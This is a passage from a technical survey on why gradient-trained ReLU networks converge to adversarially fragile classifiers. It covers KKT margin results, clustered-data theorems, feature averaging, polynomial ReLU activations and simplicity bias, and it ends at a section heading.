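The theorem concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c multiplies every score by c^L for some fixed L. According to Vardi's survey, ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections (links that bypass a layer) and no offsets after the first layer. The two-layer ReLU network has L = 2.

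Suppose gradient flow trains such a network on the logistic or exponential loss, and at some moment the loss is so low that every training point must be on the correct side of the boundary. (A misclassified point has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so a total below ln 2 is enough.) Lyu and Li proved that the loss then goes to zero while the weights grow without limit. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction of the weights converges. Together, the two papers show that the limit is the direction of a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem:

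minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i

Here θ is the list of all the weights and offsets in every layer, and ‖θ‖ is its l2 norm.

Solving this problem is the same as maximising the normalised margin, which is the smallest score margin, m, divided by ‖θ‖^L. Dividing all the weights by m^(1/L) brings the smallest score margin to 1 and the norm of the weights to ‖θ‖/m^(1/L). This norm is therefore smallest in the direction where m/‖θ‖^L is largest.

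At a KKT point, the weights satisfy the constraints and also have the form

θ = λ₁y₁∇f(x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇f(xₙ)

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the score at xᵢ with respect to the weights. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is zero for any point whose score margin is above 1. For a linear classifier, ∇f(xᵢ) is simply xᵢ, so this is the weighted sum of support vectors from the linear case.

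Lyu and Li track a smoothed version of the normalised margin, log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of weights and the loss is the sum of the exponential losses. The points with the smallest score margins dominate that sum, so the smoothed margin gets closer to the normalised margin as the weights grow. Lyu and Li showed that the smoothed margin never falls, and that it rises whenever θ changes direction. Since the smoothed margin has a fixed upper bound, θ must eventually turn very little compared with how much it grows.

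The direction θ/‖θ‖ could still circle forever, ever more slowly, and Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it does. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for networks built from standard layers, such as linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, by proving that the path traced by the direction has finite length.

For a linear classifier, every KKT point is optimal, but the constraints of a ReLU network are not convex, so a KKT point can be far from optimal. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two training points, (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both labelled +1, and a network of two neurons without biases. If the first neuron starts active at both points and the second at neither, the second has zero gradient and never changes. The first neuron must then produce both scores, which requires ‖θ‖²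 = 8, whereas using one neuron for each point would require only ‖θ‖² = 3.88. Ordinary random initialization leads to the worse solution in a fixed share of runs, and the gap grows without bound as the two points approach opposite directions.

A proof that training produces fragile networks has to cover every KKT point, because the theorem does not determine which one training reaches.

### Small weights and nearby boundaries

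In a linear classifier without an offset, a point with a score margin of 1 is at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the most distant boundary. In a ReLU network, ‖θ‖ includes the weights and offset of every neuron, but the input margin at a point depends only on the neurons that are active at or near that point. A negative offset can keep a neuron inactive everywhere near a training point, which makes the network more robust there but also adds to ‖θ‖.

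Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training points in d dimensions. The jth coordinate of point xⱼ is √d and all its other coordinates are zero, so the points are at right angles to one another. The first half have label +1 and the rest have label −1. They compare two networks that each have one neuron per training point and use the label yⱼ as that neuron's output weight:

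- with offsets: f(x) = the sum of yⱼ·max(0, 2xⱼ·x/d − 1)
- without offsets: f(x) = the sum of yⱼ·max(0, xⱼ·x/d)

In both networks, only neuron i has a positive output at xᵢ, and that output is 1. Every training point therefore has a score margin of exactly 1.

In the network with offsets, every neuron except neuron i has an input of −1 at xᵢ. A perturbation has to raise another neuron's coordinate by √d/2 to activate that neuron, or lower coordinate i by √d/2 to bring neuron i's output to zero. So no perturbation shorter than √d/2 can change the label. For d = 10,000, this distance is 50.

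In the network without offsets, the input to each of the other neurons is exactly 0 at xᵢ, so any increase in a neuron's coordinate activates it. For a point with label +1 and d = 10,000, adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to points with label −1 makes each of those neurons contribute −0.0004. Together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 0.04 × √5,000, or about 2.83, and one half as long brings the score to zero.

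The network without offsets also has weights half as large. Its smaller parameters give it a better value of the margin problem's objective, but it is much less robust.

Neither network is a KKT point, but for the same data a network with only two neurons is. Let P be the sum of the points with label +1 and N the sum of the points with label −1. The network is

f(x) = max(0, p·x + ¼) − max(0, q·x + ¼), with p = (3P − N)/(4d) and q = (3N − P)/(4d)

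At a point with label +1, the first neuron's output is 1 and the second neuron's input is 0. Near the training points, the decision boundary is (P − N)·x = 0, where the two neurons cancel. This is also the boundary of the maximum-margin linear classifier for these points. It lies at a distance of only 1 from each training point, whatever d is.

The table compares the three networks for d = 10,000. Doubling a neuron's output weight while halving its input weights and offset changes ‖θ‖ but not the function, so the table uses the smallest ‖θ‖² that such rescaling can give. Lyu and Li note that the normalised margin of a fully connected ReLU network is a lower bound on its input margin. Here that bound is 1/‖θ‖² because every score margin is 1.

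| Network | ‖θ‖² | Input margin guaranteed by the normalised margin | Shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron per point, offsets of −1 | 20,004 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| One neuron per point, no offsets | 200 | 0.005 | 1.41 |
| Two neurons (KKT point) | 2.45 | 0.41 | 1 |

The guarantee improves from row to row while the actual robustness gets worse. Small weights do keep the boundary from being extremely close to the data, but the guarantee has to cover the case where all the neurons change together in the worst direction. The robust network's offsets prevent this, which the bound doesn't account for.

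### The theorems of Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir

The example shows that a network with smaller parameters can have a decision boundary closer to the data. Vardi and colleagues proved in two theorems that, for certain datasets, training always leads to a fragile network even though a robust one exists.

Their Theorem 3.1 generalises the network by adding offsets. It assumes that all m training points have length √d and that, for some c below 1, the inner product of any two different points is at most c·d in absolute value. The network needs at least m neurons. Neuron j has output weight yⱼ, input weights 2xⱼ/(d(1 − c)) and offset −(1 + c)/(1 − c). At training point xⱼ, neuron j has an input of 1 and all the others have inputs of −1 or less. A perturbation of length (1 − c)√d/4 changes each of these inputs by at most ½, so it cannot change the label. The same argument works for any perturbation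 shorter than twice that length.

This condition on the inner products is mild in high dimensions. Random points are very likely to have inner products below d/2, even when the number of points is any fixed power of d, provided d is large enough.

Theorem 4.1 gives the negative result, under a stricter condition. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different training points, and let at least a share c of the points have each label. If

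m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1))

then every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point is fragile at every training point. There is a single vector z, a positive multiple of y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ, that changes all the labels. Subtracting z from any point with label +1 gives a score of −1 or less, and adding it to any point with label −1 gives a score of 1 or more. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m)/c.

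The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low enough loss. Better optimisation would not help, because the best solution of the margin problem is itself a KKT point. Adding a tiny penalty on the size of the weights would not help either. Lyu and Li cite a proof that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best network approaches the one with the largest normalised margin.

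The proof uses the KKT conditions for a single neuron. To simplify, suppose its output weight is +1. Its input weights and offset are then

w = a₁y₁x₁ + … + aₘyₘxₘ and b = a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ

where the a's are non-negative and aᵢ is zero for any point at which the neuron is inactive. For an output weight of −1, the signs are reversed. The same coefficients determine both w and b, which rules out the robust construction. In the example with orthogonal points, a neuron with weights 2xⱼ/d would have to have an offset of 2/d, or 0.0002 for d = 10,000, instead of −1.

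Vardi and colleagues first prove that every training point has a score margin of exactly 1. If a point's score margin were larger, its multiplier would be zero, and its score would have to come entirely from other points that are almost at right angles to it. That is possible only if one of those points has a very large coefficient. But then that point's score margin would also be above 1, so its coefficient would have to be zero, which is a contradiction.

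Next, they subtract a multiple η of y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ from a point xᵢ with label +1. This sum has a large inner product with w because each training point in w also appears in the sum. The point's inner product with itself contributes d, while its inner products with the other m − 1 points can cancel at most p each. The subtraction therefore lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight. It also raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight, by at least η(d − mp) times the sum of that neuron's coefficients.

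Raising the input to an inactive neuron has no effect until the input passes zero. This protects the point in the robust network, because the inputs to the other neurons are far below zero. At a KKT point, the inputs to inactive neurons cannot be that low. If a neuron is inactive at xᵢ, then xᵢ does not appear in its weights, and each point that does appear can lower the neuron's input by at most p + 1 times that point's coefficient. A multiple of η = (p + 1)/(d − mp) is therefore enough to raise the inputs of all the negative neurons to zero or above.

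From there, any further movement lowers the score. The negative neurons must have substantial coefficients in total, since otherwise they could not give the points with label −1 their scores of −1. The score therefore falls at some minimum rate, which limits how far the point has to move before the score drops by 2.

The length of z depends heavily on the data. Vardi and colleagues derive a constant of about 25, after generous rounding. For 3,332 orthogonal points in 10,000 dimensions, half with each label, this constant gives a length of 88, which is more than the 50 that the robust network withstands. But the unrounded formula in their proof gives 8.7. If the number of orthogonal points grows in proportion to d, this length stays about the same, while the robust network's guarantee grows like √d.

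For random points, the theorem is informative only in much higher dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, two random points of length 100 typically have an inner product of around 100 in absolute value, and the largest among a dozen such points is likely over 200. The condition then allows only about a dozen points, and even the unrounded formula gives a perturbation z longer than the distance between two of them. As d grows, the permitted number of random points grows roughly like √d and the length of z like d^(1/4), ignoring logarithms, so z eventually becomes much shorter than the points themselves, which have length √d.

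### Experiments with more data than the theorem allows

Vardi and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on random points of length √d with random labels, for d from 100 to 1,000. The number of points ranged from d^0.5 to d^1.5, which is 32 to about 31,600 points when d = 1,000. To get as close as possible to a KKT point, they raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and trained until the exponential loss was below 10⁻³⁰. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

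After training, the researchers identified the points on the margin, meaning those with a score margin no more than 10% above the smallest. With d^0.5 points, all of them were on the margin. With more data, at least 92% were. The researchers then measured how far they had to move these points along the theorem's direction, the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the points on the margin, before the network's label changed for all of them. The distance was far below √d in every experiment.

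The number of neurons had almost no effect. With d training points, networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons needed perturbations of nearly the same size. The fragility in these experiments is therefore unlikely to come from having too few neurons.

The comparison with √d is less conclusive for the largest datasets, though, because the robust construction needs at least one neuron per training point and the networks in that experiment had only 1,000 neurons. Theorem 3.1 therefore does not show that a robust network of that size exists for 31,600 points. The labels were also random, so accuracy on new points would have been no better than chance.

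### Clustered data and new test points

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed this last limitation by studying a task on which trained networks do well on new data. The data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. All points in a cluster have the same label. Each example is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

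Frei and colleagues proved that if d is large enough and there are at least k·(ln d)² training examples, every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point is very likely to classify almost all new examples correctly. This holds for any number of neurons, so even a network with far more weights than training examples does not overfit harmfully. Any method has to see each cluster at least once, so the number of examples required can't be reduced by more than the logarithmic factor.

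The same networks are fragile. If each label belongs to at least a fraction c of the clusters, there is a vector z of length at most a constant times √(d/k)/c with the following effect. As before, subtracting z from examples labelled +1 and adding it to the others changes the network's prediction for nearly every new example. This time z is a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label.

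A robust network exists for this task too. It has one neuron per cluster, with input weights equal to 4/d times the centre and an offset of −2. For large enough d, it classifies nearly all new examples correctly and withstands perturbations of length √d/8. This is much longer than √(d/k) when there are many clusters, and the ratio of the two lengths grows in proportion to √k.

Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the trained network with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the k cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, divided by d. The linear classifier's score at each centre has the correct sign and a size of about 1, but it also responds to changes along all k centres at once. Its weight vector has length about √(k/d), so a perturbation of about √(d/k) brings the score to zero. Near any example, the robust network responds to only one centre. The networks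 at KKT points are nonlinear, but Frei and colleagues proved that they too respond to all k centres at once.

When σ is 1/√d, examples lie within a distance of about 1 of their cluster's centre. The nearest-image classifier is then accurate on new examples, and changing its label takes a perturbation proportional to √d. The trained network is equally accurate on the same data but much less robust. The fragility therefore cannot come from the data, and it cannot come from the architecture alone because the robust two-layer network exists.

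The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice. With 10,000 dimensions, σ = 0.01 and centres exactly at right angles, they allow at most 26 clusters. For 26 clusters, a perturbation of about 20 brings the linear classifier's score to zero, compared with 50 for the robust network at a cluster centre. This difference is modest, and the theorem does not specify the constant for trained networks. With σ = 1, the conditions require about 1.4 million dimensions even for two clusters. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the results hold for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier could separate the classes.

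### Why one perturbation works on many inputs and networks

In both papers, the direction of z is essentially the sum of the points or centres labelled +1 minus the sum of those labelled −1. Only its sign depends on which example the attacker wants to change. Experimenters had already found such universal perturbations in trained networks, where a single perturbation changes the labels of many inputs.

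In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, the direction z depends only on the training set, so it works on every two-layer network that training could reach, whatever its width or starting weights. In Frei and colleagues' theorem, the direction depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so two networks trained on entirely different samples from the same clusters are vulnerable to the same perturbation.

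This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues found early on that perturbations made for one MNIST network also fooled another trained on different images. If both networks respond to all the directions that distinguish the classes, a small step along many of these directions at once will lower the score in both.

The theorems do not prove that this is what happens in image classifiers. They prove that a shared perturbation z exists, but an attack on a real network usually computes a separate perturbation for each image. That perturbation can be shorter than z and may point in quite a different direction.

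### Deeper networks

The parameter-space margin theorem holds for homogeneous networks of any depth, but the proofs of fragility cover only two layers. In a deeper network, the weights of a neuron in a later layer are a combination of the previous layer's outputs instead of the training points. The key step about inactive neurons would then require those outputs to be nearly orthogonal, and they may not be, even when the inputs are. Vardi and colleagues list deeper networks as an open problem.

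There is some evidence that the margin theorem describes a wider range of networks than the proofs cover. Ji and Telgarsky found that the normalised margins of all CIFAR-10 training images stabilised in a DenseNet, which has skip connections and offsets, much as they did in a network that meets the theorem's assumptions. Lyu and Li found that the normalised margin also kept rising in convolutional networks with offsets in every layer. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the KKT conditions to work out which examples a network was trained on, and reports that they are also useful in practice for other architectures.

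Lyu and Li found that longer training made an MNIST network more robust. This is consistent with the theorems, which compare the limit of training with the most robust network that the architecture can represent, not with earlier stages of training. Robustness can increase throughout training and still end far below what is possible. Lyu and Li also observed that robustness grew at a different rate from the normalised margin, and they suggest that the network's steepness may have changed during training.

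### Real images

Image datasets are far too large for Theorem 4.1. Even if all the training images were at right angles to one another, the theorem would allow at most 261 images for MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, and 1,024 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 colour values per image. The training sets contain 60,000 and 50,000 images. The images also aren't at right angles to one another, because pixel values are never negative, so two images that are bright in the same places have a large positive inner product unless one first subtracts an average image.

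Vardi and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows any amount of data, as long as the points on the margin meet the conditions. The other points have multipliers of zero, so they do not affect the weights. In this version, only the points on the margin are provably fragile. Frei and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict whether the conditions will hold, because which points are on the margin depends on the trained network.

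Clusters are a more plausible model of images, since a class such as "horse" may consist of several typical views. But the clusters in the theorem are round, have nearly perpendicular centres and are so far apart that a linear classifier can separate the classes. Frei and colleagues chose well-separated clusters so that a robust classifier would exist.

### Finite training

Both fragility theorems apply to exact KKT points, which the network reaches only in the limit of infinite training. Smorodinsky and colleagues showed how slowly the boundary can approach its limit, even in a two-neuron network. Lyu and Li proved that training passes through approximate KKT points after a finite time, but the fragility theorems don't include a threshold for how close the approximation has to be.

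The experiments by Vardi and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their networks were fragile after finite training. But they trained these networks to a loss of 10⁻³⁰, whereas standard 32-bit code rounds cross-entropy to zero at around 10⁻⁷. The results therefore do not show how robust such networks are when ordinary training stops.

Stopping early would not necessarily avoid the problem. Vardi and colleagues cite several proofs that ReLU networks with random weights, like those at the start of training, are also vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. The theory predicts fragility at the start and end of training, though under different assumptions, and covers little of the period in between. *Feature Averaging* (2024) begins to cover that period by following gradient descent from small starting weights, instead of assuming that the network already fits its training set.

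## How networks average features, and what makes them separate features instead

The KKT proofs of fragility describe the limit of training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan, Lyu and Li analyze what each neuron learns during training, on data much like those of Frei and colleagues. Each neuron ends up responding to all the clusters that share a label, whereas the robust network has a separate neuron for each cluster. Finer labels or a different activation function can make the neurons separate the clusters, even with the same type of loss.

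### What each neuron learns

The data again form k clusters in d dimensions around centres of length √d. Here the centres are exactly at right angles to each other, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and each label has a roughly similar number of clusters. The noise is about as long as a centre, but hardly any of it points along any one centre, so the clusters are still easy to tell apart.

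The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network with 2m neurons. Half of them, the positive neurons, have an output weight of 1/m, and the negative neurons have an output weight of −1/m. Li and colleagues keep these output weights fixed. They train the input weights and offsets with gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from very small random values. Each step changes the input weights of a positive neuron by

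w ← w + (η/(nm))·(the sum of pᵢyᵢxᵢ over the training points at which the neuron is active)

where pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(sᵢ)), as in the linear case. All the scores start near zero, so every pᵢ starts near ½.

A neuron with random weights is active on about half the examples in a typical cluster, so the first step adds a little of every positive centre to each positive neuron and subtracts a little of every negative centre. The paper's synthetic experiment uses 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 examples, 10 neurons and a step size of 0.001. A neuron's input at a training point typically starts within 0.001 of zero. For a positive neuron, the first step raises this input by about 0.015 at a typical point with label +1 and lowers it by about as much at a typical point with label −1. After this step, the positive neurons are active at almost all the positive points and few of the negative ones.

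From then on, all the positive neurons receive nearly the same updates, because an active ReLU neuron moves towards a training point by an amount that does not depend on how strongly the neuron responds to it. A neuron that started slightly closer to one cluster therefore gets no extra push towards that cluster. The clusters also stay in balance, because if the score margins in one cluster fall behind, its pᵢ become larger and the margins catch up.

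Theorem 4.5 states that after a number of steps of order 1/η, the input weights of every positive neuron are very likely to be close to

w = λ·(the sum of the centres with label +1)/d

The negative neurons have the same form but use the sum of the other centres. A sum of centres points in the same direction as their average, so this is called feature averaging, where a feature is the direction of one cluster centre. The offsets are close to zero, and λ grows logarithmically with the number of steps. The result holds until the number of steps is exponential in about √k, and during that time the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly.

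The theorem requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for 10 clusters if the constant is 1. The experiment with d = 3,072 showed the same averaging, so this condition is probably much stricter than necessary. Averaging also persisted with 50,000 examples instead of 1,000, and with centres of unequal length. The researchers also tested centres that were not exactly at right angles, but only up to a cosine of 0.009. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so this was a weak test.

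Averaging turned out to require small steps and small starting weights. Larger ones do not necessarily make the network robust, however, because the KKT proofs apply to any starting weights from which training reaches a low enough loss.

### One push against every cluster

Suppose there are five clusters with each label. Let P be the sum of the positive centres and N the sum of the negative ones. Apart from a constant factor, the score of the averaging network is

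f(x) = max(0, P·x/d) − max(0, N·x/d)

At a positive centre, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Subtracting a tenth of P from the input lowers the first term to 0.5, because that term loses 0.1 for each of the five positive centres, even though the input contained only one of them. Adding a tenth of N raises the second term by 0.1 for each negative centre, to 0.5, so the score is zero.

As in the theorem of Frei and colleagues, the same perturbation works at every positive centre, and its reverse works at every negative one. The perturbation has length √(d/k), or 17.5 for d = 3,072. A neuron dedicated to the example's own cluster would respond only to the component along that cluster's centre, which has length 5.5.

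Any two centres are √(2d) apart, so a classifier that returns the label of the nearest centre withstands perturbations of up to half that distance, √(d/2), which is 39.2 here.

The proof of Theorem 4.5 uses a perturbation at least four times as long as √(d/k). This perturbation is shorter than √(d/2) only if there are more than 32 clusters, so for 10 clusters the evidence of fragility comes from the calculation above and the experiments.

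### Labelling the clusters

Li and colleagues then keep the data and the cross-entropy loss but label each example with its cluster instead of its class. The network now has k outputs, each the average of a few ReLU neurons without offsets. Its score for the original two-class problem is the total softmax probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative clusters.

With these labels, training on examples from cluster 1 raises output 1 and lowers every other output, including those for clusters of the same class. A neuron that feeds output 1 moves towards the centre of cluster 1 and away from the other clusters that activate it. By Theorem 4.7, its weights are close to λ/d times that one centre after on the order of k⁸/η steps. Nearly all new examples then keep their correct two-class label under every perturbation up to √d/10. No classifier can improve on this by more than a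 constant factor, because the centres are only √(2d) apart.

The softmax does the same job as the negative offsets in the robust network of Frei and colleagues. It takes the exponential of each output, so one large output outweighs many small ones. This only works if λ reaches about log k, because each of the k − 1 other outputs adds exp(0) = 1 to the total even when it is zero.

A network trained on finer labels can still be fragile. Proposition 4.8 describes a network in which the weights for cluster j are that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. At the centre of cluster 1, output 1 is 2d, the other outputs for that class are d, and those for the opposite class are 0. Output 1 exceeds every other output by at least d, so the cross-entropy is exponentially small in d, yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the two-class label. Theorem 4.7 therefore depends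 on gradient descent from small weights as well as on the labels.

For each of these classifiers, the table gives the distance from a cluster centre to the two-class decision boundary, as a fraction of the centre's length, when each label applies to half of the clusters.

| Classifier | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging network | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, with outputs added for one class and subtracted for the other | 0.41 | 0.14 |
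| Network of Proposition 4.8 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Nearest centre, which the softmax network approaches as λ grows | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The second row shows that separate neurons are not enough by themselves to make a network robust. If the network simply adds their outputs, an attacker can produce a large total by raising many of the wrong neurons slightly.

### Experiments with two labels and ten

On the synthetic data with two labels, each positive neuron pointed about equally towards all five positive centres. With ten labels, each neuron pointed towards one centre.

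Li and colleagues found the same contrast in CIFAR-10 after merging its first five classes into one and its last five into another. They took a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only a small two-layer network at the end, treating the average output of the earlier layers for each class as that class's feature. The earlier layers had presumably learned to separate the ten classes, so the experiment shows averaging only in the final layers. They got the same result in a similar test with image features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text.

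Among ResNet18 networks trained from scratch, those that learned from ten labels were more accurate under attack on the two-class task than those that learned from two. This held for both l2 and l-infinity perturbations, on the merged CIFAR-10 task and on telling even from odd digits in MNIST.

These tests may understate the benefit because the researchers left out the softmax when they turned the ten-label network's outputs into a two-class answer. They simply added five outputs and subtracted the other five. On the synthetic data, this method corresponds to the second row of the table, where the calculated distance is 0.41 instead of 0.32. The softmax version in the theorem could reach 0.71.

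Ten labels are not enough for images, though. The ordinary MNIST network that Paiton and colleagues attacked was trained on all ten digit labels and was still fragile. A digit may contain smaller clusters that the labels don't distinguish, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. Li and colleagues cite other studies in which labelling the parts of objects made image classifiers more robust, which fits the idea that finer labels can help.

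### A polynomial activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the neurons instead. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, gives a neuron the output

v·max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

where v is its output weight. With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU neuron's output multiplied by cos^(p−1), where cos is the cosine of the angle between x and w. A larger p therefore weakens the response to inputs that are not closely aligned with the neuron.

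They use the same kind of clusters, scaled so that each centre has length 1. When the starting weights are small enough, the neurons first change direction during training while staying tiny, and then grow without changing direction much.

In the first phase, each positive centre pulls an active positive neuron towards itself in proportion to cos^(p−1) of the angle between them. If a neuron's cosines with two positive centres are 0.6 and 0.3, then with p = 1 the two pulls are equal, so the 2:1 ratio between the cosines shrinks and the neuron turns towards the average. With p = 2 the pulls are also in the ratio 2:1, so the ratio between the cosines stays the same. With p = 3 the pulls are in the ratio 4:1, so the ratio between the cosines grows until the neuron points at one centre. Min and Vidal proved a version of this for when the training data are exactly the centres. A positive neuron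 close to the class average stays close when p = 1, while for p of at least 3, a neuron that starts outside a small region around the average never enters it.

A higher power p also reduces the combined contribution of weak responses. Five wrong neurons that each respond with 0.2 contribute a total of 1 when p = 1, but only 0.04 when p = 3. With one neuron per cluster and p of at least 2, the distance from a centre to the boundary is 0.71 for any number of clusters, the same as for the nearest-centre classifier.

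For small noise, the theory predicts that a ReLU network fails at a perturbation size of about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters (0.32 for 10 clusters), and a pReLU network at about 0.71. In an experiment with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the important neurons of the ReLU network pointed at the two class averages, while those of the pReLU network with p = 3 covered all ten cluster centres. The pReLU network was much more robust. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile, but the pReLU network remained robust.

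At the time, it was only a conjecture that training leads to these two solutions. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half in their setting. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other half for p above 2. (A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, which here means noisy clusters around centres at right angles.)

They also proved that 0.71 is the limit for any classifier. The midpoint between a positive and a negative centre is √2/2, or about 0.71, from both, and a classifier can give it only one label. If half of the clusters have each label, an attacker with perturbations of this size can defeat any classifier on at least half of the examples. As the noise shrinks, the pReLU network's robustness comes arbitrarily close to this limit, even though it was trained without adversarial examples.

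The proof uses gradient flow on the squared loss, not on cross-entropy. It also assumes that each neuron starts clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random weights in many dimensions do not satisfy this assumption, because they are almost at right angles to every centre. In simulations, training from random weights still found the robust network, but the neurons took longer to line up with the centres.

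### Polynomial activations on images

Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks on the ordinary ten-digit MNIST task and attacked them under three norms. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Perturbation | ReLU (p = 1) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
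| l-infinity, 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| l2, 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| l2, 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| l1, 10 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

As p increases, clean accuracy hardly changes, while accuracy under attack rises in every row. The gain is large but leaves much room for improvement. Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept 68.99% accuracy at an l2 distance of 2, although it had a different architecture and faced a different attack.

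The cluster theory does not fully explain these figures. This task has no merged classes, and the starting weights were the usual size instead of very small. The improvement with p = 2 is also surprising, because the theory does not predict that neurons separate at that power.

When networks were trained to tell even digits from odd ones, larger p again made them more robust, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. The neurons' outputs did vary in more directions across the training images than those of the ReLU network, and Min and Vidal suspect that this made the networks more robust.

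They also grouped the 256 categories of Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, into ten arbitrary superclasses. They trained pReLU networks on features from a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet. Both test accuracy and robustness improved as p increased.

### Networks that ignore features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied a related failure, in which a network uses only the simplest feature that predicts the label. For example, a classifier could tell white swans from bears by colour, which is simple but fails on polar bears, or by shape, which is more complicated but more reliable.

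Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces that the decision boundary needs. In their artificial data, one coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 coordinates also determines the label, but its values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

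Networks trained on all 50 coordinates used only the simple one. Replacing the values of the other 49 with values from random examples barely changed the scores, while doing the same to the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance. The networks could learn the banded coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent.

A classifier that combines all d coordinates can have an l2 input margin of order √d, because an attacker has to change many of them. But changing one coordinate by a fixed amount could fool the trained networks.

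The preference for the simple feature can even reduce clean accuracy. In another dataset, the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the others, now with seven bands, predicted it correctly every time. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and classified about 95% of test examples correctly.

Shah and colleagues also made images by placing a handwritten 0 above a car for one class and a 1 above a truck for the other. Several standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had no other cue. An attack on one network placed 99.3% of its perturbation on the digit's pixels.

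Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with the hinge loss. The data have one simple coordinate, one coordinate with three bands, and many coordinates of pure noise. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the simple coordinate are about √d times as large as those on the banded one, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the banded coordinate, one class has the value 0 and the other has +1 or −1 equally often. The gradient contributions from the +1 and −1 examples largely cancel early in training, so the weights on this coordinate hardly move.

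Li and colleagues describe feature averaging as a form of simplicity bias, since it also produces a nearly linear classifier. But the two kinds of data need different remedies. A robust network has to respond to one feature at a time in the cluster data, where each example contains only one, and has to combine the features in the banded data, where each example contains all of them.

This may be why adversarial training had different effects on the two datasets. On the cluster data, it pushed neurons towards separate features, though less than cluster labels did. On the banded data, it increased the margin somewhat by combining several simple features when available, but the networks still used none of the complicated ones.

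It is hard to say which case photographs resemble more, because there is no agreed list of their features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data for this reason, and propose a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### How much depends on the loss

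When the starting weights are small, the choice of standard loss has little effect on which features the neurons learn first. Min and Vidal point out that all the scores are still near zero while the neurons are turning, so only the slope of the loss at a score margin of zero matters. That slope is −½ for the logistic loss, −1 for the exponential and hinge losses, and −2 for the squared loss. Each loss has the same slope for every training point, so changing the loss changes only how fast the neurons turn. Replacing cross-entropy with another of these losses would therefore not prevent ReLU neurons from turning towards the class averages in this phase.

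The loss matters more once the scores differ between examples. Min and Vidal's analysis of the first phase extends directly to cross-entropy, but their analysis of the second phase, in which the neurons grow, does not.

Even how a network's function is parameterized can change the boundary it learns. Removing the division by ‖w‖^(p−1) from the pReLU network does not change which functions it can represent, because the output weights can compensate. Min and Vidal trained both versions with p = 3 on 20 clusters, from small starting weights. Both classified the training data perfectly, but the version with the division was nearly as robust as possible, while the other was fragile. A four-layer ReLU network and a network with the smooth tanh activation were also fragile on the same kind of data. The boundary learned with a standard loss therefore also depends on the labels, the architecture and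 the starting weights.

The pReLU network also became fragile when training started from large random weights. Min and Vidal attribute this to the data lying close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

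## Directions in which the data hardly varies

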